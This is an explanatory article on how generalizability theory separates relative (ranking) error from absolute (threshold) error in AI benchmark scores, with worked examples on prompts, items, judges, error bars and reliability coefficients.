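# Relative and absolute error when benchmarks are used to rank AI models or to test them against a threshold

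## Ranking models versus judging one against a threshold

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The scores can be used to rank models, for example by how well they write software, or to judge whether one model is above or below a threshold, such as a pass mark or a level of skill that its developer considers dangerous. No score is exact, because it depends on which questions the testers picked, how they worded the instructions and who graded the answers. Some of these choices raise or lower all models' scores together, which leaves the ranking unchanged but can move a model across the threshold. Others favour one model over another, which distorts the ranking. Generalizability theory, a statistical theory of measurement from psychology, calls the error in a model's standing among other models relative error, and the error in the level of its score absolute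 error.

In this example, three models, A, B and C, answer the same questions under two prompts that word the instructions differently. The pass mark is 65. The table gives two imaginary sets of results, a "shift" and a "swap".

| Model | Shift: prompt 1 | Shift: prompt 2 | Shift: average | Swap: prompt 1 | Swap: prompt 2 | Swap: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
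| B | 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All models | 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In the shift results, every model scores ten points lower under the second prompt. The order is still A, B, C, with the same margins, so a buyer looking for the best model would choose A under either prompt. But B passes the threshold of 65 under the first prompt, with 70, and fails under the second, with 60. In the swap results, A scores highest under one prompt and B under the other, so the top model on a leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score) would depend on the prompt. A and B still pass the threshold under both prompts, and C fails under both.

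In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever the testers want the score to describe, here a model. A facet is a condition of testing that could have been different, or "a set of similar conditions of measurement" in the words of *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992). The two prompts in this example belong to one facet. AI benchmarks have several more: the questions or tasks, which psychologists call items; the judges, human or model, who grade the answers; and, where the model works as an agent, the scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions.

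The object of measurement depends on what one wants to know. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a simulated study in which three language models graded written requests by 120 learners of English. In that study, the learners' texts are the object of measurement, and the language models are a facet, like examiners in a school.

The main effect of a facet is the part of its influence that raises or lowers every model's score equally. In the shift results, the six scores average 65. The first prompt averages 70, so its main effect is +5, and the second prompt's is −5. Model A averages 75, which is 10 above the overall mean. Adding these up for A under the first prompt gives 65 + 10 + 5 = 80, which matches the table, and the same method works for the other five scores. In the swap results, it fails for A and B. Both prompts average 70 there, so neither has a main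 effect, and the sum for A is 70 + 5 + 0 = 75 under either prompt. But A scored 80 under the first and 70 under the second. The differences of +5 and −5 are the interaction, the part of a condition's influence that varies from model to model. For B the differences are −5 and +5, and for C they are zero.

If each model has only one score under each prompt, testers can't tell a real interaction between model and prompt from noise. A language model often gives a different answer on a second run, so A's five extra points might be luck. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) treats the interaction and the remaining error as one quantity in a design this simple. To separate them, testers have to run each model several times under each prompt.

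People usually base a decision on one prompt or a few, but they rarely care about those prompts in particular. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues, who founded the theory, wrote in 1972 that the ideal basis for a decision would be something like "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations", in a passage that Shavelson and Webb quote. Cronbach and his colleagues called this mean the universe score. If the two prompts in the table were the only acceptable ones, each model's universe score would be its average over the two. B's universe score in the shift results would be 65, exactly the pass mark, and either prompt alone would give a score five points off. In the swap results, A and B would both have a universe score of 75, so the ten-point lead that each shows under one of the prompts would be entirely error. In practice there are far more than two acceptable prompts, and testers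 can only estimate the universe score.

Under the theory, whoever uses the score decides what belongs in the universe. In the 1992 module, Brennan imagines one investigator who accepts college teachers with a doctorate in English as graders of essays, and another who is interested in high-school teachers. Their universes differ, and neither is wrong. Likewise, if a benchmark's rules permanently require the first prompt, B's universe score in the shift results is 70 and B passes. That result is legitimate but narrow, since it covers B's performance under only one wording.

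Close agreement between repeated runs of one model is not enough to show that the grades are reliable. In the simulated study, repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the three models disagreed about which texts were better, and Kishore found that this disagreement was the largest source of error in the data set.

The theory expresses the size of each influence as a variance component, which is the variance (average squared deviation) that the influence contributes to a single score. If the three models and two prompts are the whole population, the shift results have a prompt component, σ²(k), of 25 (five squared) and an interaction component, σ²(mk), of zero. In the swap results, σ²(k) is zero and σ²(mk) is about 16.7.

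Real data nearly always contain some of each. Shavelson and Webb describe a 1978 study in which two interviewers separately questioned twenty survivors of a disaster, and two raters then scored the survivors' anxiety. Differences between survivors had a variance component of 1.84. The interviewers' main effect was 0.49, so survivors generally scored somewhat higher with one interviewer than with the other. The interaction between survivors and interviewers was 1.82, almost as large as the variance between survivors, so who appeared anxious often depended on the interviewer. These estimates are rough because they come from only two interviewers. A clinic with room for only the ten most anxious survivors could ignore the main effect, as long as the same interviewers saw everyone, but not the interaction. A clinic that treated everyone above a set score would have to account for both.

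Absolute error therefore includes all of relative error and more, which is why Brennan concludes that relative interpretations of scores are less prone to error than absolute ones. In the swap results, the pass-fail verdicts stay the same only because the pass mark of 65 is far enough from the scores of A and B. With a pass mark of 75, A would pass under the first prompt and fail under the second, and B would do the opposite.

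Common shifts leave a ranking unchanged only if all the models are tested under the same conditions, though. Suppose A's developer reports its score under the second prompt from the shift results, and B's developer reports one under the first. Both report 70, so A's ten-point advantage disappears. Comparing these scores depends on their absolute levels, even if the goal is only a ranking. Kishore therefore groups comparisons across studies with different prompts with pass marks, as uses for which absolute error matters.

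### How psychology came to separate the two uses

Classical test theory, which goes back to papers that the psychologist Charles Spearman published from 1904, makes none of these distinctions. It treats an observed score as a true score plus "a single undifferentiated random error term" (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*). That was enough for Spearman, because he wanted to correlate tests with one another to study intelligence, and there is little sign that he cared about interpreting individual scores (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, in *The History of Educational Measurement*). An examiner who marks everyone ten points too low does not change a correlation. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth had already divided the error in examination marks into parts due to the tasks, the markers and the interaction of the two, but Clauser and colleagues found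 no reference to his work in the early literature on test theory.

In 1957 Cronbach and his collaborator Gleser started a handbook of measurement theory. They began with reliability, believing that others had already studied it thoroughly, and never moved on to other topics. Their work became generalizability theory, which they published in three papers between 1963 and 1965 and then in a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), written with Nanda and Rajaratnam. They used analysis of variance, a method for dividing the variation in data among its sources, to work out how much error each facet contributes. The early papers already gave separate formulas for relative and absolute error. Cronbach later admitted that the 1972 book "proved indigestible". *My current thoughts on coefficient alpha and successor procedures* (2004), by Cronbach and Shavelson, appeared after Cronbach's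 death. It argues that reliability coefficients suited the psychology of Spearman's time, but that newer uses of tests call for the standard error, the typical size of the error in points.

Educators reached the same distinction by a different route. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article by the education researcher James Popham for the educators' association ASCD, describes how the psychologist Robert Glaser came to it. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each score by comparing it with the scores of earlier trainees, which worked well for filling a limited number of places. He later took up programmed instruction, whose practitioners revised their teaching materials until nearly every student mastered them. Comparing students then became pointless because nearly all the scores were close to perfect. In 1963, the year of the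 first paper on generalizability theory, Glaser proposed comparing scores with a described body of skill or knowledge instead. He called this criterion-referenced measurement, as opposed to norm-referenced measurement, which compares test takers with one another.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced decisions

In Popham's example, a student who correctly spells 90 percent of a list of 250 hard words might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the other students did. The percentile is a norm-referenced interpretation, and the 90 percent is a criterion-referenced one. Popham objects to calling the test itself norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, because a school can interpret the same test both ways. He also insists, in the ASCD article, that the "criterion" is the domain, here the list of words, and that the level a student ought to reach is a separate decision.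 A threshold for dangerous AI capabilities likewise needs both a description of the capability and a score that counts as too much of it.

Shavelson and Webb relate this to relative and absolute error. The difficulty of the test form a person happens to get affects the estimate of their level, so it counts as error in an absolute decision. It is the same for everyone who takes that form, so it doesn't change their ranking.

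Picking a model from a leaderboard is a norm-referenced decision. If a company wants the best coding assistant, a test that is too hard for all the models to the same degree will not affect its choice. The same is true for a researcher who compares a new training method with the old one on the same test. A developer makes a criterion-referenced decision when it declares that its model has not reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Such declarations are part of AI companies' safety frameworks. Ranking last out of five models does not show that a model is below the threshold, since all five may be above it. If the testers' prompt left all five models scoring ten points below what they can normally achieve, the ranking would not change, but the declaration could be false.

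Some decisions require both ranking models and testing one against a threshold. A hospital may want the best available model for summarizing patient records, but only if it makes fewer mistakes than some maximum. The hospital then needs a reliable ranking and a reliable estimate of how many mistakes the top model makes, and a benchmark might well provide only one of these.

Popham and Husek pointed out in 1969 that much of traditional psychometric theory did not work well for criterion-referenced tests, as *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* recounts. One reason is that classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between the test takers. If everyone has mastered the material, there are hardly any true differences, and reliability falls towards zero even when each student's score is only a point or two off. A benchmark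 that the leading models have nearly solved has the same problem. If they all score between 95 and 97, it is of little use for choosing the best of them, but it may still show beyond reasonable doubt that they are all above 80.

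## How relative and absolute error are defined and computed

In the simplest design the items are the only facet, and every model answers the same ones. The theory treats each score as a sum of four terms. In Brennan's notation, with models in place of his persons, the score of model m on item i is

X(mi) = μ + ν(m) + ν(i) + ν(mi)

Here μ is the mean over all the models and items that could have been in the study. Each ν (the Greek letter nu) is an effect, a distance above or below that mean. The model effect ν(m) is positive for a better-than-average model, and the item effect ν(i) is positive for an easy item. The residual ν(mi) is whatever remains, so it combines the interaction between model and item with the chance variation in a single run. Suppose the mean is 0.60 (60 percent of all answers are right), model A is 0.10 better than average, and an item is 0.20 easier than average. The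 first three terms then add up to 0.90. If A gets the item wrong and scores 0, the residual is −0.90.

Each kind of effect averages zero and the effects do not correlate with one another, so their variances simply add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(i) + σ²(mi)

This requires the models and the items to be random samples from very large populations, which Brennan admits is "seldom if ever literally true". Benchmark questions aren't chosen at random, but the idealization is useful. Brennan also points out that a normal distribution isn't required.

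### One facet: models and items

People judge a model by its average over many items. Brennan writes a capital I for a set of n items, which makes the average score

X(mI) = μ + ν(m) + ν(I) + ν(mI)

ν(I) is the average of the n item effects, and it is positive if the testers happened to pick an easy set. Averaging n uncorrelated quantities divides their variance by n, so the variance of ν(I) is σ²(i)/n and the variance of ν(mI) is σ²(mi)/n. The variance of the model effect, σ²(m), does not depend on n.

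In these terms a model's universe score is μ + ν(m), and absolute error, Δ, is the observed average minus the universe score:

Δ = X(mI) − [μ + ν(m)] = ν(I) + ν(mI)

σ²(Δ) = [σ²(i) + σ²(mi)] / n

For relative error, δ, the relevant quantity is how far a model stands above or below the average model. On the chosen items, the average over all models is μ + ν(I). The observed standing is therefore X(mI) − [μ + ν(I)], and the true standing is ν(m). Subtracting one from the other cancels ν(I), the common shift, and leaves only the residual:

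δ = X(mI) − [μ + ν(I)] − ν(m) = ν(mI)

σ²(δ) = σ²(mi) / n

If σ²(i) and σ²(mi) are both 0.10 and a benchmark has 500 questions, the absolute error variance is (0.10 + 0.10)/500 = 0.0004. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.02, or 2.0 percentage points. The relative error variance includes only σ²(mi), so it is 0.10/500 = 0.0002, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. These values are realistic for models that answer about 72 percent of questions correctly. Right-or-wrong scores with a share p correct have a variance of p(1 − p), which is about 0.20 when p is 0.72, and this matches the sum of the two variances.

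The two coefficients compare these variances with the variance of the universe scores:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)]

If the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, σ²(m) is 0.0025. The generalizability coefficient Eρ² is then 0.0025/0.0027, or 0.93, and the dependability index Φ is 0.0025/0.0029, or 0.86. Φ can't exceed Eρ², because they have the same numerator and the denominator of Φ has the extra term σ²(i)/n, which can't be negative. They are equal only if all the items are equally difficult.

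Classical test theory did not need to distinguish relative from absolute error because it assumes that alternative forms of a test are parallel, which includes having the same average difficulty. Under that assumption ν(I) is always zero, so the absolute error Δ equals the relative error δ. Generalizability theory assumes only that the forms are random samples from the same universe, so one form can be harder than another.

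The symbol Eρ² stands for an expected squared correlation. It is roughly the squared correlation to expect between observed scores and universe scores, and also roughly the correlation between two tests that each draw n items at random. Φ has a different denominator, the average squared distance of the observed scores from μ. (A variant, Φ(λ), also takes account of a cut score.)

Both coefficients run from 0 to 1, so they look easier to interpret than they are. Brennan has some sympathy for the signal-noise ratio, which is universe-score variance divided by error variance and therefore doubles whenever the error variance halves. With the coefficients, equal gains can require very different increases in the number of items. Raising Eρ² from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22 percent more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111 percent more.

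### Estimating the components

Testers have to estimate the variance components from a table of scores. The usual method uses mean squares, which analysis of variance produces for the models, the items and the residual. MS(m) reflects the spread of the models' averages, but some of that spread is residual error, because even equally good models would get slightly different averages. The same is true of MS(i) and the items. Subtracting the residual mean square corrects for this. With nᵢ items and nₘ models, the estimates are

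σ²(m) = [MS(m) − MS(mi)] / nᵢ

σ²(i) = [MS(i) − MS(mi)] / nₘ

σ²(mi) = MS(mi)

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tests whether six small open models differ in accuracy on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark in 14 subjects. The models got between 23.8 and 29.1 percent right. The paper doesn't use generalizability theory, but its published accuracies and test statistics imply mean squares of about 0.56 for the models, 0.53 for the questions and 0.13 for the residual. These give variance components of about 0.0003 for the models, 0.07 for the questions and 0.13 for the residual.

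A single answer therefore gives almost no information about which of these models is better. Over 1,497 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points for relative error and 1.1 points for absolute error, while the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Eρ² is 0.78 and Φ is 0.69.

Those values are modest for such a long test because the six models have such similar universe scores, as also happens on a nearly solved benchmark. If their universe scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the error variances stayed the same, both coefficients would be about 0.99. A high coefficient can therefore reflect a varied choice of models more than a precise benchmark. Brennan advises almost always reporting the error variances with the coefficients.

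With only six models, the estimate of σ²(m) is also rough. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory, though they add that every theory involving sampling has the same problem. An estimate can even be negative if the models' averages happen to differ by less than we would expect from the residual. Cronbach and his colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero.

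### Several facets

With more facets there are more components, but one rule covers them all. A facet is random if its conditions stand for a larger universe to which the testers want to generalize. Relative error variance takes every component that contains both the model and a random facet. Absolute error variance takes every component that contains a random facet, whether or not it contains the model. Each component is divided by the number of conditions over which the testers average. For nᵢ items crossed with nₖ prompts, this gives

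σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(mk)/nₖ + σ²(mik)/(nᵢnₖ)

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(i)/nᵢ + σ²(k)/nₖ + σ²(ik)/(nᵢnₖ)

The last term in the first line again includes the random variation of a single run. With repeated runs, this noise has its own term, which averaging also divides by the number of runs. It counts toward both relative and absolute error because the noise in one model's run does not affect the other models.

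Brennan illustrates the rule with an imaginary writing test. Each person responds to several essay prompts, and several raters mark every essay. The writers are the objects of measurement, so they correspond to the models in a benchmark, while the prompts correspond to its tasks and the raters to its judges. The first column of numbers below gives the components for one essay marked by one rater, and the second gives them for an average over three essays and two raters.

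| Component | One essay, one rater | Three essays, two raters | Role if both facets are random | Role if essay prompts are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.25 | 0.25 | universe score | universe score |
| Essay prompt | 0.06 | 0.02 | Δ | none |
| Rater | 0.02 | 0.01 | Δ | Δ |
| Writer × prompt | 0.15 | 0.05 | Δ and δ | universe score |
| Writer × rater | 0.04 | 0.02 | Δ and δ | Δ and δ |
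| Prompt × rater | 0.00 | 0.00 | Δ | Δ |
| Writer × prompt × rater, with residual | 0.12 | 0.02 | Δ and δ | Δ and δ |

If both facets are random, the relative error variance is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. The main effects of the essay prompts and raters add 0.03, so the absolute error variance is 0.12. The standard errors on the marking scale are 0.30 for relative error and 0.35 for absolute error. Eρ² is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74, and Φ is 0.25/0.37, or 0.68.

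A decision study uses the same components to predict how a different test would perform. Doubling the raters to four would raise Eρ² to 0.78 and Φ to 0.72. Doubling the essay prompts to six, with two raters as before, would raise them to 0.82 and 0.77. Both changes double the number of marks the raters have to give, but adding prompts helps more because the largest error component is the interaction between writers and prompts, which extra raters do not reduce.

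Another option is to keep three essay prompts and two marks per essay but give each prompt its own pair of raters. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calculates the effect using Brennan's numbers. Individual differences between raters average out better with six raters than with two, so for the same number of marks, the absolute error variance falls from 0.12 to 0.10 and Φ rises to 0.71.

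### Fixed facets

A facet is fixed if the testers want to generalize only to the conditions they used. Its main effect is then no longer part of the error, because those conditions will be the same every time. Its interaction with the object of measurement becomes part of the universe score. If an essay test always uses the same three prompts, a writer who does especially well on them will do so whenever the test is given, so that advantage is part of what the test measures.

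In Brennan's example, fixing the essay prompts raises the universe-score variance from 0.25 to 0.30. The relative error variance falls to 0.04, made up of the interaction between writers and raters and the three-way residual. Adding the raters' main effect of 0.01 gives an absolute error variance of 0.05. Eρ² rises to 0.88 and Φ to 0.86. (Brennan's 2003 paper has the labels δ and Δ the wrong way round in its formulas for this case, but its numerical results are right, and the NCME slides have the correct labels.)

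The essays and marks are the same as before, so the improvement comes entirely from a narrower claim. Kishore's simulated study, in which language models grade learners' texts, gives another example. With four prompts and three grading models, Eρ² is 0.93 and Φ is 0.90 if the grading models represent all capable ones, but 0.98 and 0.96 if these three are the only graders of interest. Kishore considers the higher figures legitimate only for a claim about the decisions this panel would produce.

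Whether a facet can reasonably be treated as fixed depends on whether it will change when the measurement is repeated. Jorgensen and Jak (2026), in *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs*, discuss a survey in which teachers answer four questions about the parents at their school. The survey is repeated every four years with the same questions but new schools, which inevitably bring new teachers. Jorgensen and Jak therefore accept the questions as a fixed facet, but not the teachers.

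Benchmarks also give every model the same questions, but this alone doesn't justify treating the questions as fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that doing so makes sense only if those particular questions matter in themselves, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Most benchmarks are supposed to measure an underlying ability, so another equally good set of questions could have given a different score. Whether a scaffold is treated as fixed or random likewise determines whether its interaction with the model counts as signal or error.

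### Error bars and paired comparisons

Most error bars on AI benchmarks are calculated with ordinary statistical methods. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) recommends dividing the variance of a model's question scores by the number of questions and taking the square root. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, this is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion of right answers and n is the number of questions. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population", which makes them a random facet in generalizability theory.

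One model's scores vary from question to question because of both ν(i) and ν(mi). The square of Miller's standard error, averaged over models, is therefore [σ²(i) + σ²(mi)]/n, which is σ²(Δ). So the usual error bar around a single model's score describes absolute error. In the example above, with 500 questions and 72 percent correct, it is 2.0 points.

It is the wrong error bar for comparing two models that answered the same questions. Subtracting B's average from A's gives

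X(AI) − X(BI) = [ν(A) − ν(B)] + [ν(AI) − ν(BI)]

The difficulty of the question set, ν(I), cancels. The first bracket is the true difference and the second is the error, with variance 2σ²(mi)/n, or 2σ²(δ). If the models had answered different random sets of questions, I and J, the error would also include ν(I) − ν(J), and its variance would be 2σ²(Δ). In the example with 500 questions and both components at 0.10, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points with the same questions and 2.8 with different ones. At the usual 95 percent level, a lead has to exceed 3.9 points with the same questions and 5.5 with different ones. Matching the precision of 500 shared questions would take 1,000 different questions per model.

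Shavelson and Webb note that relative and absolute error are equal when each model gets its own random items, because the difficulty of the items then can't be separated from interactions between the model and its items.

Miller derives the same result from covariance. An unpaired comparison ignores that both models answered the same questions and adds their squared standard errors. A paired comparison uses the difference between their scores on each question, which subtracts twice the covariance of the scores, divided by n, from that sum. On average, that covariance is σ²(i), because two models' scores have only question difficulty in common. In Miller's example, two models' scores vary evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5. Miller writes that pairing lowers the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the reduction is actually one half. Each model has a variance of 1/12 and the covariance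 is 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12.

On the MMLU-Pro questions, the standard error of a difference between two of the six models is about 1.6 points without pairing and 1.3 with it. Mandujano Reyes found that five of the fifteen pairs of models differed significantly at the 5 percent level with either method, so pairing changed little. A ranking needs more than a correct standard error for each pair, because the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. After a correction for the fifteen tests, only three of the five differences remained significant. In a simulation with four equally good models, the uncorrected tests found at least one difference in 19 percent of cases, when the rate should have been 5 percent.

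Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models across many benchmarks. For many of these benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on a question was close to the variance of a single model's score. This happens when 2σ²(mi) is close to σ²(i) + σ²(mi), which means that σ²(i) and σ²(mi) are about the same size, as in the 500-question example. For those benchmarks, the ordinary error bar on one model's score is also about right for the difference between two models, provided both answered the same questions once.

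Much of σ²(mi) in such data is luck. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In paired comparisons the prediction noise is usually larger, and testers can reduce it by averaging over repeated answers. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, shows how much this can help. For models that solve about half of the problems, the standard errors of a difference, in percentage points, are roughly these:

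| Comparison | One answer per question | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 4 |
| Paired | 4 | 1–2 |

Pairing removes the item effect and averaging removes most of the run-to-run noise, leaving mainly the real interaction between models and questions. With both, a lead of 2 to 4 points can be significant, whereas an unpaired comparison with single answers requires a lead of 11 points.

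Sampling more answers per question has diminishing returns. Miller considers a benchmark on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance of the score on a single question, and randomness in the model's answers contributes 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers lower the variance of the model's average score by a third and four lower it by half, but no number of answers can lower it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions.

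A leaderboard can print one error bar beside each model for absolute error. This is harder for relative error, because 2σ²(δ) is an average over all pairs of models, and the value for a particular pair can be far from it. For example, two versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the estimated difference between them is unusually precise. Wang therefore argues that, in general, no single error bar per model can be right for every comparison, although on most of the benchmarks the pairs were similar enough for a common figure to work. The exact calculation requires each model's score on each question, so when developers publish only averages, readers have to use the unpaired formula.

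### What ordinary error bars leave out

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands one passage can get many answers wrong. In generalizability theory, the passages are a further facet, and their variance component is divided by 588, not 9,622. Miller uses a clustered standard error, which adds the covariance between questions in the same group. For an Anthropic model on DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent.

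Prompts and judges cause a similar problem. If testers use only one prompt, σ²(k) and σ²(mk) are divided by one, however many questions there are. Suppose that the choice of prompt shifts all scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that σ²(i) and σ²(mi) are again 0.10 each. With 500 questions, the ordinary error bar is 2.0 points and the true absolute standard error is 2.8. With 50,000 questions, the ordinary error bar shrinks to 0.2 points, but the true standard error is still 2.0. In simulations, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also found that 95 percent intervals contained the correct value less often as the number of test items grew. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small.

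A test with one prompt also can't show how large the problem is, because the interaction between models and that prompt can't be distinguished from real differences between the models. The interaction therefore inflates the estimate of σ²(m), and with it both coefficients. The NCME slides call this "the problem of one".

The usual 95 percent interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but estimates uncertainty poorly for those with fewer than a few hundred. HumanEval, with 164 problems, is in that smaller range.

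### Equivalent coefficients

Researchers in other fields use the same two coefficients under different names. The best known is Cronbach's coefficient alpha, from 1951, which psychologists report for nearly every questionnaire. When all the objects of measurement answer the same items, and testers estimate the components from mean squares, alpha is identical to the estimate of Eρ². If the items are scored only as right or wrong, it is also identical to KR-20, a formula that Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. In terms of mean squares, all of them equal

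1 − MS(mi)/MS(m)

For the six models on MMLU-Pro, MS(m) is 4.45 times as large as MS(mi), which gives 1 − 1/4.45, or 0.78, as before. Brennan stresses that alpha equals Eρ² only for this design and these estimates. If prompts or judges are added as facets, alpha across items is no longer the Eρ² that the decision requires. Alpha also measures only relative error, so it can be close to 1 on a benchmark that is far too hard or too easy.

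The other family is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which medical researchers often use to check whether measurements agree. It is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the subjects. McGraw and Wong (1996) reviewed the distinctions between its several versions in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*. Their notation uses C for consistency and A for absolute agreement, followed by the number of measurements in the average. Jorgensen and Jak connect consistency to relative error and absolute agreement to absolute error. The formulas below treat models as the subjects and items as the measurements.

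| Form | One item | Average of n items |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | ICC(C,1) = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mi)] | ICC(C,n) = Eρ² |
| Absolute agreement | ICC(A,1) = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(i) + σ²(mi)] | ICC(A,n) = Φ |

Software and older papers often use Shrout and Fleiss's names for these coefficients: ICC(3,1) for the consistency of single measurements and ICC(2,1) for their absolute agreement. It matters whether a published value refers to one measurement or to an average. For the same data on the six MMLU-Pro models, ICC(C,1) is only about 0.002, while ICC(C,1497) is 0.78.

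In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend calculating both the consistency and the absolute-agreement coefficients, without first choosing a statistical model. If the two are nearly equal, there is little systematic shift between the measurements. If consistency is clearly higher, some measurements give generally higher values than others, and the paper advises reporting both coefficients.

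## Why ranking errors come from model-by-condition interactions

When two models take a benchmark under the same conditions, the main effects of those conditions shift both scores equally and so cancel from the gap between them. Apart from run-to-run noise, a prompt, judge, scaffold or set of questions can therefore reorder the models only through an interaction, meaning that it affects one model's score more than the other's. The order reverses if the interaction favours the weaker model by more than the stronger model's true lead.

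How often the weaker model scores higher depends on the size of the stronger model's true lead. If each interaction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two models' interactions has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The weaker model then scores higher 36 percent of the time when the true lead is 1 point, 24 percent when it is 2 points and 4 percent when it is 5 points. Interactions should therefore mostly reorder models that are nearly tied.

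*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 39 language models for the German public sector, and its check of the prompts shows this pattern. Fifteen of the models summarized 850 EU legal documents under three prompts, ranging from a generic instruction to a detailed template with four sections. The average score rose with the detail of the prompt, from 0.673 to 0.681 to 0.694. The ranking also changed, which would not have happened if every model's score had shifted equally. Some models moved by up to seven places, and by up to ten on one of the three metrics that make up the score.

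Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averaged 0.683 between prompts, so about one in six pairs of models changed order. The large moves were in the middle of the table, where scores were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places. Scores spanned 0.242 from best to worst, and the top and bottom groups stayed apart under every prompt. These results cover only one task, summarization, and one dataset. Summarization gives models more freedom in how they respond than the benchmark's other tasks do.

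The choice of questions also changes the order of models. When Dalerci and colleagues ranked all 39 models on question answering using only public data, the models' positions differed by an average of 4.2 places from those in the ranking that included the benchmark's private datasets. They recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers. In question answering, only 2 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had 95 percent intervals that did not overlap, and 16 models shared the top tier. A paired test would probably separate more neighbours.

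### Why more questions cannot make up for a single judge

Testers can average out interactions between models and questions by asking more questions, but this doesn't remove the effect of a judge's preferences. A judge that favors one model's writing style will probably favor it on every question, so the advantage remains in the average however long the test is.

With nᵢ items, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs of each judge on each answer, the relative error variance is

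σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(mj)/nⱼ + σ²(mij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

Here σ²(e) is the run-to-run noise. With one judge, nⱼ is 1. As nᵢ grows, every term shrinks towards zero except σ²(mj), which doesn't contain nᵢ. The generalizability coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

Eρ² → σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]

If the judge is a fixed facet, this ceiling disappears, because σ²(mj) then counts as signal.

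The formula follows from standard algebra. Anand (2026) measured the ceiling for benchmarks that AI researchers use in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. The study covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine language models graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set of questions that Anand selected because the systems' answers to them differed in quality.

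Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge, run through a different provider. Anand considers the other six, all current models, the more realistic panel. For both panels, the table gives the ceiling and the number of judges needed to reach an Eρ² of 0.8, a conventional standard, with 30 questions and three runs.

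| Questions from | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed, nine-judge panel | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

With the nine-judge panel, none of the four sets reaches a reliability of 0.8 with a single judge, no matter how many questions are used. With the six current judges, only MT-Bench falls short, and only slightly (95 percent interval 0.68 to 0.87). A reliability figure for a benchmark is therefore incomplete without the judges it covers.

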